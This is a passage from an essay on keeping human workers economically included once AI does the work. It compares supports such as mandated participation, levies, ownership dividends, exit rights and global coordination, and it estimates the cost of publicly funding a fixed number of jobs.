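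### What each support needs if people contribute nothing

The supports differ most once the worker no longer contributes anything, because someone must then pay to keep her in her role or give her another source of income.

| Support | What it protects | What it needs if people contribute nothing | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required participation | The job | Voters who want the rule and inspectors who can enforce it | Reviews become a formality or work moves abroad |
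| Levy on human-free companies | The job | A tax that grows relative to machine costs | Companies evade it or leave |
| Ownership | Her income | Courts and governments that uphold her claim | The state cuts the dividend or people sell their shares |
| Exit rights | Her independence | An income and abilities outside the system | She can't afford to leave or no longer wants to |
| Worldwide coordination | The other rules | An authority that still wants people included | It changes its aims or preserves a bad order |
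| AIs that value their partners | Her life and wellbeing | Ties that the AIs can't get from anyone or anything else | Copying, recording and replacement |

Ownership and exit rights work well together, since dividends make it possible for a worker to leave and the right to leave makes her work voluntary. Neither gives the company a reason to keep her. A rule requiring human participation does, but only while companies can't escape it. Preventing that takes something like worldwide coordination, unless the work is tied to one place, as filling a fuel tank is.

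Society could find it easier to pay for human workers as machines improve, even though each company would have more to gain by avoiding them. Ten million jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $400 billion, or 0.4 per cent of a $100 trillion economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold and pay stayed the same, the cost would fall to 0.004 per cent. A government could therefore fund a fixed number of jobs from general taxation instead of taxing each product made without people. Companies would have little reason to evade the rule if the government paid the full cost of each worker, including any delays the worker caused. But the workers might reasonably ask to receive the $40,000 without having to work for it.
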